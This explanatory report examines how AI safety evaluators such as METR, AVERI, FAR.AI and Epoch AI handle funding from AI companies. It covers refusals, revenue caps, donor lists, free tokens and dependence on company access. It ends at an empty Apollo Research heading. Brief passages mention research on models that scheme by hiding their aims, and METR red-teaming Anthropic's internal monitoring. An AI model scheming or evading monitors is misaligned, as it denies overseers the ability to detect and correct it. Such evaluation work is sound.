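# Funding disclosure and no-industry-money policies at AI safety evaluators

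## Who tests AI models and how money reaches the testers

An AI safety evaluator is an organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's models or reviews its safety claims. Most of this work concerns frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Evaluators need money for salaries and computing, and much of the money in the AI field belongs to the companies they test or to people who got rich from those companies. Several evaluators therefore publish rules about whose money they accept, or lists of their funders.

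Five organisations illustrate the range of evaluators. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on a computer and studies whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from the people who run it. In January 2026 it announced that it was changing from a nonprofit project into a public benefit corporation, a company that can take investors' money but has a public mission in its charter (Apollo Research, 2026). FAR.AI is a research nonprofit that also sells consulting to AI developers. Epoch AI, another nonprofit, publishes data on AI progress and builds benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), including FrontierMath, which OpenAI paid for. AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute) is only loosely an evaluator. It is a think tank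 that advocates universal outside audits of frontier companies, and it plans some pilot audits of its own. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026).

### What an outside test is for

AI companies test their own models first. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI companies, groups the work outsiders add by its purpose. Some of it checks the company's own tests. If a company reports that a model falls just short of a dangerous threshold in autonomous AI research, an evaluator can re-run those tests. It can also review the method, for example to judge whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. In other work, the evaluator runs new tests, using its own tasks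 or trying hard to get around the model's safeguards. Outsiders also sometimes fill a gap in the company's staff, as when a biosecurity specialist designs a test for the company to use internally, but this doesn't give readers an independent check on the company's claims.

In October 2025 alone, METR published a review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk and an account of its advice to OpenAI on safety experiments for the gpt-oss model family.

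Companies cite outside testers' work because it adds credibility that their own staff cannot provide. A company writes its own system card, the report it publishes with a model, so sceptical readers discount it. They give more weight to a paragraph in the card reporting that outsiders looked for a dangerous ability and did not find it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, which also tests frontier models, attributes the legitimacy of outside evaluations to "their independence and absence of conflicts of interest". If readers think the company bought the finding, they will trust it about as little as the rest of the card.

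Outsiders can rarely check an evaluator's findings by repeating the test, because evaluators often work with unreleased models and confidential documents. METR staff assign information to one of six levels of secrecy under a policy that covers funding and relationships with companies as well as model access (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies usually grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders seldom see, and that companies can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting evaluations.

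Economists use the term "credence good" for a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it, such as a car repair. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to AI test scores, which stand in for abilities that users cannot assess directly. The paper also notes that evaluators may face a conflict of interest when they take pay from the companies they evaluate or sell them services. Users who cannot judge a score themselves rely on what they can learn about the evaluator, and its source of funding is one of the few relevant facts that an outsider might be able to look up.

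A result could be compromised without being false. An evaluator chooses which dangers to look for, how long to try to draw an ability out of a model before concluding that the ability is absent, and how to word its findings. A reader can't tell from "We found no evidence of this" whether the model lacks the ability or the tester stopped early. A conflict of interest is therefore worth knowing about even when nobody suspects dishonesty, and having one does not imply that the evaluator gave in to it.

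### Seven routes from company wealth to an evaluator

In the examples below, Larkfield is an invented evaluator, and Corvane is an invented frontier AI company whose models Larkfield tests. The other names are real.

1. Fees for tests. Corvane pays Larkfield $400,000 to spend six weeks on a new model before release. Apollo Research, in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), generally asks for fair market value for such work. FAR.AI charges developers market rates where it can, and the reason it gives in *We are committed to transparency* is that cheaper work would subsidise private companies.
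2. Corporate grants. Corvane gives Larkfield $1 million for general support, with no test attached. Larkfield owes nothing specific in return, so whether the grant comes again next year is a matter of Corvane's goodwill.
3. Free tokens and credits. Tokens are the fragments of text by which companies meter and bill the use of a model. Corvane lets Larkfield run up $2 million of use and sends no invoice. The general term is in-kind support: help in the form of free model access, tokens or computing credits instead of cash. METR makes use of free tokens, and Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, names five companies that have offered AVERI credits.
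4. Gifts from staff. A Corvane engineer sells some of her shares and donates $50,000. AVERI has several non-executive employees and alumni of frontier companies among its donors, while METR does not accept donations from frontier company employees.
5. Gifts from founders or investors. An early investor in Corvane, who has made a fortune on the stake, writes Larkfield a personal cheque for $3 million.
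6. Grants from philanthropists who hold shares. A foundation keeps a tenth of its endowment in Corvane stock and grants Larkfield $2 million. The cash itself may come from somewhere else entirely, say an old property fortune. But the foundation will have more to give away if Corvane thrives, and less if a damning report sinks it.
7. Pooled industry funds. Corvane and four rivals pay into a common fund, whose managers award Larkfield $500,000. A real fund of this type is the AI Safety Fund. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million between them, Apollo Research among them.

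Gifts from individuals and foundations often pass through an intermediary funder, which recommends how to spend other people's money or passes it on. This makes the gifts harder to trace. The largest intermediary in this field is probably Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It reports that it has directed more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). For most of that time it worked primarily with one partner, Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* by Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy. The wording of grant pages reflects this division of labour. In *Apollo Research General Support*, Open Philanthropy wrote that it "recommended" a grant of $2,178,700, a word that does not identify whose money it was.

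The Survival and Flourishing Fund works in a similar way but describes the arrangement more openly. In *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*, it calls itself a "virtual fund". It runs the applications and assessments, and donors make the gifts. Its 2025 round had a single donor, Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommendations, including $548,000 for METR and $919,000 for FAR.AI. Most of each sum was a matching pledge, payable only if other donors also gave.

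A donor-advised fund can make the source of a gift harder to trace. It is a charitable account at a sponsoring charity. The donor pays in and later advises on who should receive the money, but the sponsor makes the gift, so public records can show the sponsor's name and omit the donor's. The recipient may still know who the donor is and can name them with their consent. Epoch AI's *Our funding* marks three gifts from named people as made through donor-advised funds, the largest being $600,000 from Tallinn in January 2025. Donors of all kinds use these funds, so the label does not indicate that the money came from an AI company.

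### Refusing, capping and disclosing

Evaluators have three ways to address potential conflicts of interest. A no-industry-money policy is a published statement that the evaluator refuses funding from AI companies, even if it allows exceptions. A revenue cap is a published limit on the share of income that may come from those companies; FAR.AI sets its own at 10%. Disclosure means telling readers about funding without restricting it, usually in a donor list, with or without amounts and dates. It can also be a conflict note, which is a statement on a grant page or in a report about a tie that could bias the decision or the finding. An evaluator can combine these approaches, for instance by refusing company money and listing its other donors.

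All three easily cover fees and corporate grants because the company's name is on the payment. How well they cover other routes depends on how the evaluator words the rule and what it can find out.

| Route | Refusing | Capping | Disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees for tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Corporate grants | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Free tokens and credits | If the rule covers more than cash | If someone puts a price on them | If the list covers more than cash |
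| Gifts from staff | If the rule extends to individuals | If staff gifts count as company money | If the list gives the donor's employer |
| Gifts from founders or investors | If the rule defines who counts | If such gifts count as company money | If the list mentions the stake |
| Grants from philanthropists who hold shares | Only if the evaluator knows the holdings | Only if the evaluator knows the holdings | The funder's name, but its holdings only if it reveals them |
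| Pooled industry funds | If the rule covers indirect payments | If the evaluator counts the fund as industry | The fund's name, and its contributors with one more step |

Whether an evaluator meets the cap also depends on what counts as income. Suppose Larkfield has $10 million of cash income, including $1 million in fees from AI companies. The companies' share is 10%. If the $2 million of free tokens also counts as income, their share rises to 25% ($3 million of $12 million).

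An evaluator that discloses its funding does not have to separate permitted from forbidden money, but it does have to decide how much detail to give. Epoch AI lists donations of $70,000 or more, nearly all with an amount and a month, whereas METR names its main supporters without giving amounts. Disclosure also leaves readers to work out whether a donor has a conflict of interest, which can require knowing that the donor was an early investor in a particular company.

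Shareholdings are difficult to cover with any of the three instruments. An evaluator can ask a foundation what it owns but has no power to inspect the portfolio, and when the money comes through an intermediary, the evaluator may not know whom to ask. Evaluators can also have financial interests that don't come from donors. Epoch AI, for example, invests part of its own funds in semiconductor and AI stocks.

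### Access and personal ties

Even if Larkfield turned down all the money on these routes, it would still need access to Corvane's models. Corvane decides whether Larkfield sees the next one, how long before release, and with which safeguards switched off. This dependence on access can constrain even an evaluator that takes no payment. METR did early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to share its findings outside the companies, according to the post *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has since listed free model access among the organisation's conflicting incentives, in a discussion of fundraising in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*. The dependence may well deepen. In September 2026 Apollo Research argued that meaningful outside testing requires evaluators who work inside the company with the same access as its employees,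 which would leave them with more to lose if the company withdrew that access.

Free tokens are partly access and partly money. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, so tokens used for testing are a form of access. Tokens that the evaluator's engineers use to write their own software are much closer to money, because the evaluator would otherwise have to pay for them. METR uses its free tokens for evaluations, research and engineering.

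Evaluators can also have personal ties to a company, such as a former job there, a spouse who works there, or the hope of a job offer. These ties are common because the field is small. Barnes says METR competes directly with the companies for researchers, and AVERI's founder came from one of them. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction.

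The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, which means stepping out of the affected decision. In *Conflict of interest*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, asks people with moderate or strong conflicts to leave the decision to others, and asks those with strong conflicts to keep their opinions to themselves as well. Apollo Research keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. Recusal works when the conflict belongs to one person and a colleague can take over, but not when a grant pays everybody's salary, because then every colleague has the conflict.

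## Evaluators that say they take no money from AI companies

METR says it has never taken money from an AI company, and AVERI reportedly takes no cash from them. Companies offer both organisations free computing, and the two have different policies on gifts from company staff. METR has changed its terms since 2025, so any description of those terms needs a date.

### METR's terms and how they changed

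METR started as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. Its statements about money are spread over several mostly undated web pages and don't all cover the same thing.

On a version of its home page from July 2025 or later, METR wrote of its tests for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, "We do not accept compensation for this work." In METR's 2025 fundraising post, *FYI*, Elizabeth Barnes likewise wrote that METR had so far taken no payment from frontier companies for running evaluations. Both statements cover only payment for testing, so they could be true even if OpenAI, for example, had donated to METR for general support.

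METR's current wording is broader. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR refuses compensation for risk assessments and reviews of companies' own safety reports, as well as for model evaluations. Its About page adds that METR "has not accepted funding from AI companies", which also covers grants. But that statement describes only the past, so a corporate grant next year would make it out of date without breaking any promise in it. METR would surely have to explain such a grant, but an evaluator can remove a statement about its past with less notice than it can abandon a rule.

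METR does have a rule on gifts from company staff, and it has reversed it. In the 2025 post, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits. For example, METR excluded senior decision-makers and required staff gifts to make up less than half of its funding. The second limit was loose, since it would have let an evaluator with an income of $10 million take $4.9 million from engineers at the companies it tested.

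METR now says that it cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies. The words "at the direction of" matter because a ban on gifts made "by" employees would arguably miss gifts from an engineer's donor-advised fund, where the sponsor is the legal giver. The wording is less clear about people close to a company who don't work there, such as former employees with shares, spouses and early investors.

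METR neither dates nor explains this change on its About page or its donation page. The change came between Barnes's post and late 2026, and METR revised the donation page during 2026, since it mentions a risk report from that year. The reasons can only be guessed at, but one plausible motive is that METR's work moved closer to auditing. In 2023 it was piloting tests of whether models could act autonomously. By 2026 it was publishing verdicts on whether Anthropic's safety arguments held up, and a donation from an Anthropic engineer would have made those verdicts look less independent. METR could also better afford to turn gifts down by then. A share listing by Anthropic would also give many of its employees far more money to donate, which would make the old ceiling of one half matter in practice.

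As METR's rule on cash became stricter, its description of in-kind support became broader. On its 2025 home page, METR wrote that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had provided access and compute credits "to support evaluation research". Barnes added that several companies gave METR free access for research even when it had no evaluation under way. METR now describes its free tokens as "significant" and uses them for engineering as well. On its current pages, it names six companies that have supplied access and tokens: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and xAI. METR may receive more than before, or it may just describe the arrangement more fully. It publishes no dollar value for the tokens, so readers can't compare them with its cash income.

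METR also has a conflict-of-interest policy that covers more than donations. According to the summary on its About page, METR commits to mitigating conflicts where possible and disclosing any that remain in its reports on the company concerned. Readers looking for METR's ties to a company therefore need to check its report on that company as well as its funding page. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes one such disclosure, in which METR said that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosted some of those companies' staff.

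### Who pays METR instead

METR relies mainly on donations. On its About page, it thanks foundations (including the Sijbrandij Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, several named people, and Longview Philanthropy's and Effektiv Spenden's pooled funds, which combine many donors' money. It also credits recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The page gives no amounts or dates, and the list is intentionally incomplete, with the last few names introduced by "many others, such as".

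Figures for some of the money are available elsewhere. METR announced its first institutional-scale funding in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (October 2024). The Audacious Project, a funding collaborative housed at the conference organisation TED, raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of METR and the research institute RAND. About $17 million of that was for METR. The collaborative includes the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation. METR did not specify which members paid for Canary, so even a donor list with amounts would have named only the collaborative.

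METR's fundraising has since grown a lot. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR told donors that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, or roughly $15 million in all. In August 2026, it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Commitments can cover several years, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that refusing company money has not left METR short of funds, at least in a year of intense public interest in AI risk. Less well-known evaluators may find it harder to do without company money.

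METR's donor list doesn't show how the $71 million is divided among donors, so readers can't tell whether METR depends heavily on one foundation, as it would if that foundation had pledged $50 million.

METR also receives government money. UK AISI is among its funders, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general AI models, to help with methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. METR counts this as independent funding, and it is independent of AI companies. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, has a stricter policy and refuses money from all governments as well as from AI companies and Big Tech.

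### AVERI's terms

AVERI has disclosed more than METR about the balance among its donors but has been less explicit about what funding it refuses. In his launch post in January 2026, Brundage named Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving, Geoff Ralston, Craig Falls, the Good Forever Foundation, the AI Underwriting Company and Sympatico Ventures, along with the unnamed company employees and alumni. He said no donor provided a majority of the funding. The Decoder, a news site, put the total raised at $7.5 million, so a single donor could have given up to about $3.7 million, which would give that donor a lot of influence.

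AVERI accepts credits for using companies' models but no cash from frontier developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), a summary of an interview with Brundage. No frontier AI company appears on AVERI's donor list, which is consistent with this. But Brundage's post does not mention company cash, and a third party's summary is weaker evidence than a published policy. The summary also doesn't define "frontier developer," and AVERI could change its practice without having to revise a public policy.

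AVERI's approach to gifts from AI company employees resembles METR's old terms. Brundage describes the employees who have donated so far as "non-executive", but he did not present this as a rule about who may give.

There is a reasonable case for accepting donations from AI company employees. The Decoder quotes Brundage as saying that they give because they "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. On this view, an engineer who donates to an auditing institute is paying for closer scrutiny of her employer, against her own short-term interest, and a blanket ban turns away people who know the problem well. But an evaluator can't easily tell this engineer from a colleague who hopes for a friendly report, and readers can't tell them apart at all when the evaluator withholds their names. Employees who own shares may also want both better safety and a high valuation. AVERI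 has less reason to worry than METR because it is mainly a think tank and only plans pilot audits. If those pilots turn into regular audits of the donors' employers, its position will look more like the one METR gave up.

Refusing money from AI companies also doesn't protect AVERI from other commercial interests. AVERI advocates insurance prices that take audits into account, and one of its donors, the AI Underwriting Company, works in insurance for AI. That donor may just want better information about risk, which audits are meant to provide. But it also stands to gain if AVERI's proposals succeed, and a rule about frontier developers doesn't cover it.

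### What the refusals cover

Comparable public statements are hard to find for three other evaluators: Transluce, a nonprofit lab that builds tools for examining AI models; Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous behaviour in AI models; and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that tests whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. An organisation without such a statement may still refuse company money, but outsiders have no public commitment to hold it to. This matters most for SecureBio, because Anthropic has named it as one of its current evaluators.

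The table shows how the known terms apply to each of the seven routes by which company wealth can reach an evaluator. "Not addressed" means the public statements described above do not rule out the route.

| Evaluator | Fees for tests | Corporate grants | Free tokens and credits | Gifts from staff | Gifts from founders or investors | Grants from philanthropists who hold shares | Pooled industry funds |
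|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses | Reports none so far | Accepts | Refuses; accepted within limits in 2025 | Refuses if the donor is an employee; investors not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| AVERI | No cash from frontier developers, according to an interview summary | No cash from frontier developers, according to an interview summary | Accepts, according to the same summary; five companies have offered credits | Accepts from non-executive staff | Accepts from former staff; investors not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
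| Transluce, Palisade Research, SecureBio | No statement found | No statement found | No statement found | No statement found | No statement found | No statement found | No statement found |

METR and AVERI both say they take no fees or corporate grants from AI companies. Neither has published a position on less visible payments, such as grants from a foundation whose endowment includes AI shares, although these could be much larger than a donation from an AI company engineer.

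### Enforcing a ban on staff gifts

METR recommends that donors use Every.org, an online donation platform, for most kinds of gift, including cash and stock. According to METR's *Why donate?*, the platform then passes the money on as "batched, unrestricted donations". Every.org's *METR* page repeats the ban on employees' gifts in a notice to donors and displays some donors' names.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented evaluator, adopts METR's rule and uses the same platform. An engineer at Corvane misses the notice and gives $50,000. Eleven other people give $33,000 between them, and the platform sends Larkfield a single payment of $83,000, less fees. To enforce the ban, Larkfield has to get the names of all twelve donors, some of which may be common, and use them to find out where each person works. If it identifies the engineer, it has to return her share of the payment.

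An evaluator could make a ban on AI company money easier to check by asking donors to declare their employer, investigating every gift above some threshold, and publishing how many gifts it returned. METR describes none of these steps on its donation page, where the ban appears as a sentence in brackets. The ban seems to depend largely on donors reading the notice and obeying it.

A small gift that slips through unnoticed probably matters little, because an evaluator can't favour a donor it doesn't know about. The engineer could still tell a friend at Larkfield about her gift, which is a realistic worry in a field where evaluators and company staff share offices. But large donations are the bigger risk, and someone planning to give $3 million usually talks to the recipient first. In the 2025 post, METR invited anyone who wanted to discuss a gift to get in touch, and it can then ask who the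 donor works for. It also helps that gifts through the platform are unrestricted, so a donor can't tie the money to a project or withhold it from one.

Pooled philanthropic funds pose a harder problem. If the Corvane engineer gives to a fund like Longview Philanthropy's, and the fund's managers later choose Larkfield, she has neither made nor directed the gift to Larkfield. On a natural reading, METR's rule allows this. She has little leverage over Larkfield, which may never learn her name. However, if AI company employees supplied much of a fund's money, its managers would have a reason to keep those employees happy, and this would indirectly put pressure on the evaluators that relied on the fund.

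### Critics of the remaining donors

Evaluators that turn down company money need other funding, and some critics object to its sources. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some outside evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and in which many people regard AI as a threat to human survival. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, criticised the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations whose founders include AVERI. The forum had published an open letter urging companies to use evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman replied that many of its members had grown with money from effective altruism and shared people with one another and with industry. For example, Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former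 chief operating officer, was earlier a founding adviser at Transluce.

Some of these evaluators share donors. Geoff Ralston, for example, gives to both METR and AVERI. The implications are less clear. Company money would tempt an evaluator to reassure people, but donors who fear AI might prefer alarming results, and a ban on company money doesn't address that. METR has, however, published results that aren't alarming. One of its best-known studies found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI tools from early 2025. In 2026 it also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. These two findings don't rule out a bias in what METR chooses to study, but they count against the idea that it reports whatever its donors fear.

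### Dependence on access and free tokens

Gyges's more damaging objection is that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke, which would hold even if METR's donors were beyond reproach. Gyges was replying to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who in September 2026 committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Amodei named METR as an example and compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its supervisor for writing a harsh report, an AI company can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it likes. Gyges also compared METR with financial auditors, who would generally count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they audited.

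Anthropic went ahead in October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic also said that it expects evaluators, among other things, to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially. The financial condition is weaker than METR's own, because an evaluator could charge Anthropic a fee and still meet it if it could do without the money. Anthropic also decides who is independent enough to examine it.

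The appendix to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is the best evidence of how such dependence works in practice. METR worked under a mutual non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic reviewed the text before publication, mainly to remove sensitive information, and removed nothing. It also had a general power to veto publication. METR described the veto as a feature of a pilot and said it aims to restrict such reviews to redactions in future.

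Anthropic allowed the release of a fairly harsh review by METR, which concluded that the company's report did not adequately support its finding that the risk was very low. The report relied on a survey that asked 16 Anthropic employees whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer they could choose was a probability below 50%, and METR pointed out that an employee who put the probability at 45% and one who put it at zero would have given the same answer. METR agreed that the risk was very low only because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests.

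This shows that METR can publish serious criticism of a company that supplies its access. It is weaker evidence that METR would publish anything it found, because readers never see a review that a company has vetoed. The agreement reduces that worry because Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would have asked why if it had not appeared. There is no similar safeguard against an evaluator softening its own draft to preserve a relationship. METR acknowledged in a footnote to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its reliance on good relations with companies had shaped the process and some of the wording, though it stood by its conclusions. Four companies took part in that exercise, and METR reported more editorial independence than in earlier engagements.

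METR's staff have defended some company review as normal. After readers asked what OpenAI had removed from METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, Lucas Sato, who works at METR, wrote that the cuts were details of a checklist of assurances from the company, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He wrote that none of them changed the conclusions or the tone, and that he thought such a review reasonable for a public document that METR had not intended as formal oversight. That defence was fair for the GPT-5 report, but it is harder to apply to the work inside Anthropic, which Amodei offered as a way for outsiders to verify the company's commitments.

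The evaluators' main reply is that if they refused companies' terms, they would usually get no access. Of the 15 model evaluation reports METR lists from between March 2023 and September 2026, it produced 12 in partnership with the developer. The other three had no company involvement, and all concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that release their models' weights for anyone to download and run. An evaluator fully independent of developers could still test any model on public sale, but only after release. It would learn nothing about the models companies use internally, and little about how companies monitor them. METR staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which nobody could have done from outside. However, companies have reasons to welcome that kind of finding, so it is weaker evidence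 of independence than the critical review.

METR could give up free tokens more easily than access, at least the tokens it uses for its own engineering. For that work, it could buy released models at the public price, and with $71 million in new commitments it can probably afford much of this. Paying would use donors' money, and METR would still depend on AI companies for access. But it would end the one form of company support that METR's policy still allows for ordinary running costs. If METR keeps accepting free tokens, it could publish what they are worth.

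## Evaluators that accept company money under published limits

FAR.AI, Epoch AI and Apollo Research all take money from companies whose models they test. FAR.AI caps the amount and Epoch AI names the companies. Apollo Research restricts the form of payment but not the amount.

### FAR.AI's 10% cap

FAR.AI sells consulting to companies that build frontier models or important AI applications, and to governments, standards bodies and nonprofits. Under its policy in *We are committed to transparency*, developers pay market rates "where practical", while public and nonprofit clients can get discounts or free help. FAR.AI's leadership must approve every engagement.

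FAR.AI limits money from for-profit AI developers to 10% of its total annual revenue. The limit also covers charities that act on a developer's behalf, so the invented AI company Corvane could not avoid it by paying through a Corvane Foundation.

FAR.AI's cap limits money from developers to a tenth of its total income for the year. Because that total includes the developers' money, FAR.AI can accept up to a ninth of its other income from them. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that the organisation secured more than $30 million in funding commitments during 2025. If it received $30 million of other income in a single year, it could take about $3.3 million from developers, for a total of $33.3 million. The real allowance for 2025 may have been smaller, because some of those commitments probably cover several years.

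The amount FAR.AI can accept from developers rises and falls with its donations. Under the same policy, it could take $6.7 million if donors gave $60 million, but only $1 million if they gave $9 million. When donations are low, it might have to turn away company work just when it most wants the money. That is inconvenient for FAR.AI but useful to its readers, since an evaluator short of donations has the strongest reason to keep a paying client happy.

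The cap applies to the whole organisation, so it protects individual teams less. At an assumed cost of $250,000 a person, $3.3 million would pay for 13 people, and FAR.AI had 15 researchers when it announced its funding. The people who test Corvane's models could therefore be funded entirely by company fees while the organisation stayed under 10%. One company could also provide all the money the cap allows.

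It is also unclear which funders count as developers. FAR.AI's principal supporters include the AI Safety Fund, the pooled industry fund. That fund might well be a charitable entity acting on behalf of developers, but FAR.AI has not said how it classifies the money. If, hypothetically, $1 million of the $30 million came from the fund and FAR.AI counted it as developers' money, G would fall to $29 million and the allowance to $3.2 million. The fund's grant would use up $1 million of that allowance, leaving room for $2.2 million in fees instead of $3.3 million.

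FAR.AI promises to disclose what fraction of its revenue comes from consulting for for-profit developers, but as of August 2026 the figure was not on the page where it makes that promise. FAR.AI does post its Form 990 tax returns there, the latest for 2024. These separate fees for services from donations but don't show which clients paid the fees, so a reader can get only a rough upper limit on consulting income. Outsiders have to trust that FAR.AI is under the cap. It could settle that question by publishing one percentage a year, without naming clients, but the figure it has promised would cover less than the cap does because it would leave out grants from developers.

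FAR.AI keeps the right to publish insights from paid work if they reveal nothing confidential, and says it has turned down contracts that restricted its rights. It will hold back a finding to prevent a clear safety harm, such as exposing a vulnerability before the company has fixed it, but not to protect a company from competitive damage. It promises to tell readers when paid consulting informed a piece of research.

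However, FAR.AI also signs non-disclosure agreements and may hand over ownership of the work, and it acknowledges that it often can't comment on its tests of unreleased models. Suppose Larkfield, the invented evaluator, adopts the same policy, tests a Corvane model before release and finds that a simple trick defeats the safeguards. Corvane decides whether to fix the flaw, and Larkfield may have to keep quiet about it. After the release, Larkfield could presumably repeat the test on the public model, and it can discuss that model freely because the policy rules out any agreement that would prevent this. If Corvane uses the model only internally, the public may never hear of the flaw. FAR.AI says it may go to oversight bodies when warranted, but it does not name any.

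### Epoch AI's lists of donors and clients

Epoch AI has no cap, but it publishes far more detail about its donors. As of November 2026, the gifts with stated amounts in Epoch AI's *Funders* totaled about $50.1 million, with the earliest dating from June 2022.

| Donor | Total of stated gifts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 | 95.6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | 1.3% |
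| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | 1.2% |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | 0.8% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | 0.4% |
| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 | 0.3% |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | Not stated | – |

Almost half of the total came from a single general-support grant of $22.7 million, which Coefficient Giving made in October 2026. Epoch has become more dependent on this intermediary funder. Coefficient Giving supplied 91% of the $14.6 million in gifts dated January 2025 or earlier, and 98% of the stated gifts since. Donations below $70,000, which Epoch leaves off the list, are unlikely to change these shares much.

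METR gives no amounts, so nobody could do the same calculation for it. Epoch's disclosure makes it look more dependent than an organisation that publishes less, but it also shows readers that 95.6% of the gifts came through one funder, so they know which funder's conflicts to look into.

A name and an amount don't always reveal a donor's interests. Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher who later founded an AI investment fund. Epoch lists his $200,000 for a benchmark pilot as "awarded via Manifund", a grantmaking platform. It doesn't mention OpenAI or the fund, so a reader from outside the field would have to look him up.

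Epoch is much less precise about its clients, listing 13 organisations under "collaborations and consultations" with years and short descriptions but no amounts. Four are frontier AI companies. Google DeepMind has three entries, including model evaluations in 2025 and a 2026 test of its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark. OpenAI also has three, all concerning FrontierMath, whose original funding Epoch disclosed late. xAI has one for model evaluations, and Anthropic has one for a small benchmark pilot in 2024. The other clients include government bodies, the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia, and METR, for which Epoch worked on a software engineering benchmark.

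Epoch may leave engagements worth less than $30,000 out of its list, and it does not mark which of the listed ones were paid. The entry for a joint report with Google DeepMind, for instance, could describe a contract or an unpaid collaboration. Epoch says that most of its funding comes from grants and donations, so clients of all kinds must supply less than half. This limit is much looser than FAR.AI's 10%. If Epoch received $20 million in a year, nearly $10 million could come from AI companies.

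The entries are also dated by when the work happened, so a reader who finds "Developing the FrontierMath benchmark" under OpenAI for 2024/25 can't tell when Epoch added the line. This matters because readers of an earlier benchmark result needed the information at the time. A dated log of changes would easily solve this.

Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that it doesn't subsidise its partners, and it puts any profit into its public research. Before taking on a project, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable and whether the work will be public. The answers guide its decision, and Epoch allows exceptions to publication, for example when it advises governments on sensitive subjects. But it firmly commits to disclosing research sponsorship and agreements with industry on access to data.

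Epoch's semiconductor and AI stocks also give it a financial interest in the success of an industry it measures. It describes them as part of a diversified portfolio and says that gains would give it more capacity "in scenarios when our work matters most". By this reasoning the stocks are a hedge, since they should rise if AI advances quickly, just as society needs more research on AI. Epoch doesn't publish the names or sizes of its positions, so readers can't tell whether they include Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, whose models Epoch has evaluated for a client's purposes. Anthropic now expects evaluators that work inside it to hold no equity in the company they examine, and owning a broad AI fund could breach that condition once Anthropic's shares are publicly traded.

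### Apollo Research's change into a company

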